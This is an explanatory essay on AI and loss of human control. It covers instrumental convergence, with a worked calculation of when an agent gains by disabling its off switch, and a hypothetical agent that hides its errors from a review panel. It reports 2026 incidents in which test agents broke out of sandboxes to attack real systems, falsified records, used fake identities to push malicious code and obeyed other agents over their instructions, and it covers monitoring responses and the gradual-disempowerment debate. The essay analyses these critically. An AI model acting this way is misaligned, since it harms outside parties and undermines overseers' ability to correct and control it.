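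A reader can scroll past any post in a feed. A driver can also decline a trip, but he may need the money. In Weber's terms, the company offering the trip has power over him, as a monopoly bank has over its borrowers, even if he doesn't believe it has a right to command him.

Readers find it hard to contest a ranking because they don't see what the software left out. X's pilot tool shows some users whether X has attached labels that limit their reach, but that doesn't help readers who want different posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents an alternative, MySky, which lets users of the social network Bluesky inspect and change how their own feeds are ranked.

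Users of X can switch from the ranked feed to the chronological one, but the company has made the ranked feed the default for everyone, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. A user who switches still sees the accounts that the ranking led her to follow, unless she unfollows them. A driver who gets work through an app can switch it off at any time, but he then stops earning.

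## AI agents that act outside their instructions

X's engineers can change overnight how much weight a reply gets, and the ranking software does nothing to preserve the old weight. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that would be harder to correct. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

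Wiener's example was a checkers program. It weighted features of the game, such as captured pieces, and adjusted the weights by comparing games it had won with games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer. He concluded that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control". That is true of their moves, but the programmer can still switch off the computer.

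Wiener's argument about time is stronger. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months ago, the unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. He could have stopped the machines at any time, but he didn't have the information he needed. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand because he gets no information from them about his position. If people use a machine that acts too fast for them to correct, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

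Wiener's warning applies when people would correct the machine if they knew in time. It doesn't cover Robodebt, because officials had been warned and continued the scheme.

### Why an agent might protect its off switch

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable robot built to play chess would, unless its designers took special care, try to avoid being turned off, break into other computers and gather resources, because all of this would help it win. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged.

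Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will turn it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch, there is a 2 per cent risk of breaking something it needs, so its expected score is 0.98. An agent that picks the higher number disables the switch. The task doesn't appear in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the agent is looking for a cancer drug or sorting the post.

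But staff may notice the tampering and shut the agent down at once. If they notice with probability *q*, tampering is worth 0.98(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.90 only if *q* is below about 8 per cent. An agent with this goal therefore disables the switch only if it is skilful enough to keep *q* that low, so good behaviour by weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

Designers could subtract 0.1 from the score for tampering, which would be enough in this example. But they would also have to penalise every other action with the same effect, including misleading the person in charge of the switch.

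In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. The proof covers only perfect planners, and it is little help in predicting which goals training produces. Money would help many people achieve their ambitions, but few of them rob banks, because they care about other things too. A model trained to respect its permissions might be similar. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI agents are as single-minded as Omohundro's robot.

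### Fixed goals and unexamined goals

Instrumental convergence is a different kind of claim from Horkheimer's instrumental reason, though the two sound alike. Horkheimer diagnosed a society that judges means and no longer examines its ends. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted what an agent will do if its ends are fixed. In their prediction the means still serve the end, as when a chess robot takes over computers for the sake of chess. Bostrom expects an agent to protect its goal from change, whereas the organisations Winner describes change their goals to suit their equipment.

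The benefit office can have the problem of instrumental reason without that of instrumental convergence, or the reverse. Suppose its managers count the money they recover but have stopped asking whether recovering it does any good, and their software is ten lines of arithmetic that can't plan or protect itself. The managers are using instrumental reason, but the software is too simple for instrumental convergence.

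Suppose the public spends a year debating the office's purpose and decides that every claimant should receive exactly what the law allows. The office gives this goal to a capable AI agent, and a citizens' panel reviews the goal each spring. The agent calculates that the panel may change the goal, and that some claims owed under the current standard would then go unpaid, so it hides its errors from the panel. The citizens have examined their goal as carefully as Horkheimer could have wished, but their yearly review gives the agent a reason to deceive them.

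Both problems occur together if the managers give the capable agent their unexamined target, the amount of money recovered. Nobody is checking whether the target is wrong, and the agent has a reason to hinder anyone who starts. Better public debate would help people examine the target, but it wouldn't make the agent any easier to correct.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

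OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

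Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scoring software worked. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly assumed that the software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in late July, said the agents were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI still lists the search for solutions as a main cause.

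The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them because the transcripts were so long. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their account of the motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced an agent's actions.

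OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related server failure in July didn't know how significant that activity was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A failure of alignment means that the models' behaviour departed from what their developers intended.

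The test also lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, attempts to compromise infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company now requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down such agents automatically. That would address Wiener's problem of speed, but people would have to trust another machine to judge the agents.

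### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

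The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued the attack. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that what it was about to do would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An internal test model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

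Anthropic says none of the models pursued a goal of its own, and it blames the test set-up more than the models' alignment. This explanation is plausible for the runs in which Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, although that model reasoned in two runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

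In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but he refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Errors in some task descriptions implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged rule-breaking, but agents also acted outside the task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and can't yet say when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people.

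These figures don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12, but the institute's agents were deliberately given open internet access. Its runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. All these agents were working on hacking tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave on other tasks, such as booking flights.

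A further case followed in October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, describes an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs. The company told agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The agents had no permission to attack the site, but in persisting they followed the researchers' orders.

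Outsiders usually learn late that an AI agent has acted outside its instructions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, compiled by Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The list can't include incidents that companies never noticed or disclosed.

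### Was this instrumental convergence?

Some of the agents in OpenAI's test did what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. They stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But some agents also acted against self-preservation. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* says that agents recruited others to end their own runs deliberately, because submitting an answer might reveal something about the scorer. This is consistent with the theory, which makes staying in operation valuable only as far as it serves the goal, but it means we should not assume that an agent will always try to survive.

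Training may explain the behaviour just as well. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this. Agents could carry such a habit into a new test without working out that it would help with almost any goal. If habit is the cause, removing the rewards for cheating should largely remove the behaviour, whereas if capable agents work out the advantages for themselves, it should reappear in models that never received those rewards. We can't tell from the incidents which explanation is right, because nobody varied the training while keeping everything else the same.

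### Who obeyed, and who intervened

No one is known to have come under these agents' authority. The volunteer who refused the code treated it like any other doubtful contribution. When the clerk enters a debt because it is on his screen, he gives ten lines of arithmetic more authority over people than any of these agents had.

The agents sometimes obeyed one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An office that has its agents check one another's work can't rely on them to disagree when it matters.

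People ended the tests, but often after the damage was done. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and many of the agents' runs had finished by then. Anthropic found its incidents in July, although the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. AISI ended its tests within an hour of an alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. Like Wiener's factory owner, the people in each case could turn off the agents, but they learned late what the agents were doing.

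Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### What active loss of control would still require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have the abilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are and what the agent can reach and is permitted to do. The report lists seven relevant abilities, but experts disagree on which combination would be enough.

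| Ability | Closest evidence from the 2026 incidents | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans | OpenAI's agents divided up work over several days | They got in one another's way |
| Deception | An agent at AISI invented several identities | The reviewer rejected its code |
| Inferring what people think | The same agent studied the people it wrote to | It misjudged how to win approval |
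| Understanding its own situation | An Anthropic test model recognised a real target | Mythos 5 took real systems for a simulation |
| Evading oversight | OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records | The falsifications were small and easy to spot |
| Persuasion | Agents persuaded other agents to join in | Attempts on people failed |
| Copying itself and surviving | None reported | Anthropic says Claude did not try to copy itself out |

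The report dates from February, and events in July have partly overtaken its judgement that agents couldn't sustain long operations by themselves. Its judgement on agents' survival has held up better. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights to a new server, but models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Mythos 5 similarly failed when it tried to get money online during Anthropic's test. To outlast its developer, an agent would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it, and would have to keep both while people were looking for the agent.

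In these incidents, a project could continue after an agent stopped because the testers kept starting new agents that could read the notes. This was simpler than an agent copying itself. The agent that started the main message board at OpenAI passed its work to a successor with a larger budget. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

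## The argument that human influence could erode step by step

People could still end every test in the agent incidents of 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers, describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system resisting its owners. Companies, governments and individuals would each replace people with AI because it worked better or cost less. After enough of these decisions, people would have little influence over the societies they lived in.

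Kulveit and colleagues call a system *aligned* to the degree that it does what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to software. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
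3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

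### Votes, purchases and dependence on people

Explicit control is easy to recognise, as when a shopper boycotts a brand of coffee or a voter helps to remove a minister. People also have implicit influence, which they exert without intending to. Coffee growers, lorry drivers and baristas earn wages because firms need their work. When they spend those wages on things they want, they give other firms a reason to supply those things.

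Rulers also depend on people to enforce their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where elections offered no real choice. The authorities had assembled police, soldiers and factory militias, though some militiamen had refused to take part. Nobody gave the order to stop the march by force. A government with automated police wouldn't have to worry about whether its forces would obey.

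But a system can depend on people without serving them. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had almost no influence over it. Governments also look after some people whose work they don't need, such as retired people, who receive pensions but also vote and have children who pay taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have always lived among a working majority, and that nobody has seen a state that could function without nearly all of its people. They say people underestimate implicit influence because it has never been absent. Its constant presence also means that nobody knows how much it contributes.

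### From the economy to the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. If firms used AI for most work, that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and households would have less to spend. Firms would then earn more by supplying other automated businesses. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs that software was about to take over, which would make human workers even less competitive.

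Governments currently need citizens who earn enough to pay tax, so they have a reason to fund schools and keep voters reasonably content. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and depends less on its population.

The comparison gives their argument only limited support. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on their citizens while allowing them little say in politics. *Position* (2026), which uses the comparison to argue for a "token tax" on AI, wrongly claims that most of these citizens live in abject poverty. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy, perhaps because it already was one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared oil-producing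 countries with their own earlier history and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. None of these countries is a test of the full argument, though, because even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas and practices that have always needed people to spread them. A cult that starves its members, for example, eventually has no one left to spread its beliefs. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

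Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, which weakens the example.

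*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role. It argues that the whole process starts there, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also says social media algorithms have already shifted election results. The experiments on Facebook and X feeds don't support so strong a claim, since turning on X's ranking algorithm did not change party support.

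One system might be used to correct another. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues include such taxes among their proposals but warn that the taxes would move the problem to the state. People who used to earn their income would receive it from the government, which would gain power over them just as it stopped relying on their taxes. Supporters of the token tax want it to keep governments attentive to citizens, but it would also give governments an income that doesn't come from citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

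### Losing influence while getting richer

Suppose an economy's total income is 100, and people receive all of it. AI then expands total income to 10,000, of which people receive 300. They can buy three times as much as before, but their share of income has fallen to 3 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. A family's income might double from £30,000 to £60,000 while AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. If the cost of the family's housing, heating and food rises from £15,000 to £65,000, the family is worse off despite its larger income.

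Having a small share of the economy isn't necessarily a disaster. Belgium produces less than 1 per cent of the world's output, and Belgians still govern themselves. But they rely on their neighbours to respect their borders, and people with 3 per cent of an economy would rely on whoever controlled the rest to respect their property. Relative disempowerment is therefore dangerous partly because it could leave people unable to prevent absolute disempowerment.

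*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports a similar distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. He calls it *disenfranchisement* when AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, and *incapacitation* when they undermine people's power to get what they want. The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require his third category, *domination*, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people.

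### What is old and what is new

| Claim | Closest older argument | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Social systems serve people fairly well | Horkheimer and Marcuse said the opposite | A more favourable view of the present |
| Dependence on people gives them influence | Weber on rulers who can't replace their officials | Extends to workers, soldiers and audiences |
| AI could end that dependence | None | A forecast about machines |
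| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Winner on goals that people bend to fit their tools | Greater speed and scale |
| Failures spread between systems | Ellul on linked techniques and missing feedback | Attempts at correction can backfire |
| People may be unable to recover | Ellul on irreversible progress, Hughes on momentum | The outcome could be fatal |

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people would let this happen. Part of their explanation resembles Winner's idea of unintended drift, and the rest is competition, for which they cite Dafoe.

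The third claim is new because Kulveit and colleagues fear that the system will manage without people, while earlier critics complained that it needed them too much. In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, workers had to mould themselves to the apparatus of production, and in Ellul's, the modern factory still needed attentive staff.

Whether human influence will erode step by step depends on what machines can do and how much they cost, and critical theory has no way of finding that out. Reading Horkheimer may help an official notice that the people in her department have forgotten its purpose, but she can't learn from him whether robots will repair boilers more cheaply than plumbers in 2040.

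The first claim also has critics. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an economy devoted to endless growth already fails to serve human well-being, and that AI developed within it will probably fail too. This is close to Marx's view that the growth of capital has become an end in itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that if social systems are less aligned today than Kulveit and colleagues assume, people may already lack the means to notice the drift and correct it.

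Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that existing systems are just, so the criticism doesn't refute their argument. But it affects what people should do. If the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them, they should protect their role in it. That won't be enough if it serves them badly even while it depends on them, and O'Neill and colleagues therefore want to replace growth as the economy's goal.

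### Is society already out of control?

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, thinks that people who warn about a future loss of control have missed one that has already happened. Following Ellul, he argues that society pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have chosen. Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, warn about a particular machine that might escape its owners. Heystee replies that nobody can switch off the drive for efficiency, because it isn't located in any machine. He avoids calling this drive "rogue" because people are educated to take part in it willingly. He accepts that a rogue AI might be dangerous, but worries that talking about it convinces people that they are in control now.

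If he is right, "out of control" describes both present-day Australia, where courts and journalists eventually helped to stop Robodebt, and a country where no court, vote or protest could ever stop anything. We would then need another phrase for the difference between the two, which is what a catastrophe would add. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) marks this difference by counting disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

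Heystee's own definition contains a similar condition. He says something is out of control if it works against human purposes with "no obvious possibility" of anyone making it serve those purposes again. The end of Robodebt and the agreement to protect the ozone layer show that people have sometimes regained control.

He also repeats Ellul's claim that nuclear energy could not have developed without the bomb. But physicists in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and the United States needed reactors to make plutonium for the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. The government paid for the research because of the war, but building a reactor doesn't require a bomb.

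Heystee's criticism applies better to Bostrom than to Kulveit and colleagues, who, like Heystee, don't describe a particular machine escaping. His point about willing participation even supports their argument, because it suggests why people might give up their influence without protest.

### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that they would stay so quiet. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* account of AI risk, she expects smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to weaken institutions until some event triggers a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a collapse, since the economy they describe could keep growing while human influence erodes.

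Jedlička considers both accounts technologically determinist because in them AI advances and society merely reacts. He says the feedback they describe only makes things worse. He expects people to fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI might even provoke a movement strong enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives, a break he calls the *social singularity*.

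The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and argue that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress it. They also think people can still intervene. The history Jedlička cites is mixed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success; the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

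A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose institutions hand over 4 per cent of all important decisions to AI each year. With no resistance, AI would make all of them after 25 years. If people also take back a tenth of the decisions AI already makes each year, AI's share levels off at 40 per cent, because a tenth of 40 is the 4 per cent being handed over. If they take back only a fiftieth each year, AI still makes all the decisions after about 35 years.

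Jedlička gives reasons to expect strong resistance. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that people's power to resist will decline as they lose their economic importance. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023, one of Jedlička's examples, illustrates the problem. The writers won limits on the use of AI after 148 days because the studios needed scripts. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop needing people's work. But people can act while employers still need them, and Jedlička is right that the fear of losing this power gives them a reason to.

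Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He doesn't offer a way to predict which will happen.

### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades and people to remain in charge. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but American factories gained little from them until the 1920s because owners first had to rebuild workshops arranged around steam-driven shafts.

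In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Developers find a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model doesn't remove the delays at the later stages. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor think that these stages also give people many chances to intervene, and that controlling AI systems without first giving them human values doesn't look especially hard for engineers. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that it is harder in practice, if only because companies don't always use the safeguards they have.

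Slow adoption doesn't by itself count against gradual disempowerment, which is expected to be slow. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, makes the related point that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Electricity drove the machines in a factory but didn't decide what the factory should make, as AI might.

The dispute therefore depends on whether people will keep making decisions once organisations have adapted. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive would be in charge only formally, like the Polish job counsellors who rarely overruled their software.

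Narayanan has also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI could do this, because many of the limits on AI lie outside its design. Narayanan (2026) said in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

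Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result casts doubt on the forecast, but donating to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the forecast could still be right.

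### Do employers need people less?

The third claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that economies will rely less on human labour, and recent figures give some idea of whether this has started. In September 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting the supply of new software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

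The consulting firm McKinsey found in August that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. AI adoption among American firms overall rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures the Minneapolis Fed cited, also in August.

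Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, also in August, found no widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap. If AI explains much of the gap, the finding would fit Kulveit and colleagues' worry about training, since people who can't get junior jobs won't acquire senior skills.

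Older figures suggest that labour's share of income was falling before AI could have affected it. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, using a different measure that covers non-farm businesses, put the share at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. Most of that fall came between 2000 and the early 2010s.

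Employers still need people, but this is weak evidence about how long they will. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Suppose an order involves ten tasks, and AI can now do nine of them almost for free. The woman who does the tenth can complete many more orders, so her employer may pay her more. If AI then learns the tenth task, her wage can fall to what the software costs. A strong labour market is therefore consistent with both gradual disempowerment and normal technology until quite late in the process.

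### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Measuring AI's share of GDP would require new statistics, because national accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital and treat software as capital.

Existing models cover only parts of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who can't afford necessities. This is absolute disempowerment, and the path leaves out people who stay rich but lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1 but doesn't settle how it is divided among people, so a country where one family controlled every AI system might score well because humans would be in charge.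 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, have data on individual conversations with Claude, but not on institutions. They suggest one way the conversations and institutions could be connected. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If people work faster by letting the assistant make their value judgements, employers will favour them. The resulting work could then express values that none of the workers hold, and employment figures would not show this because everyone would still have a job.
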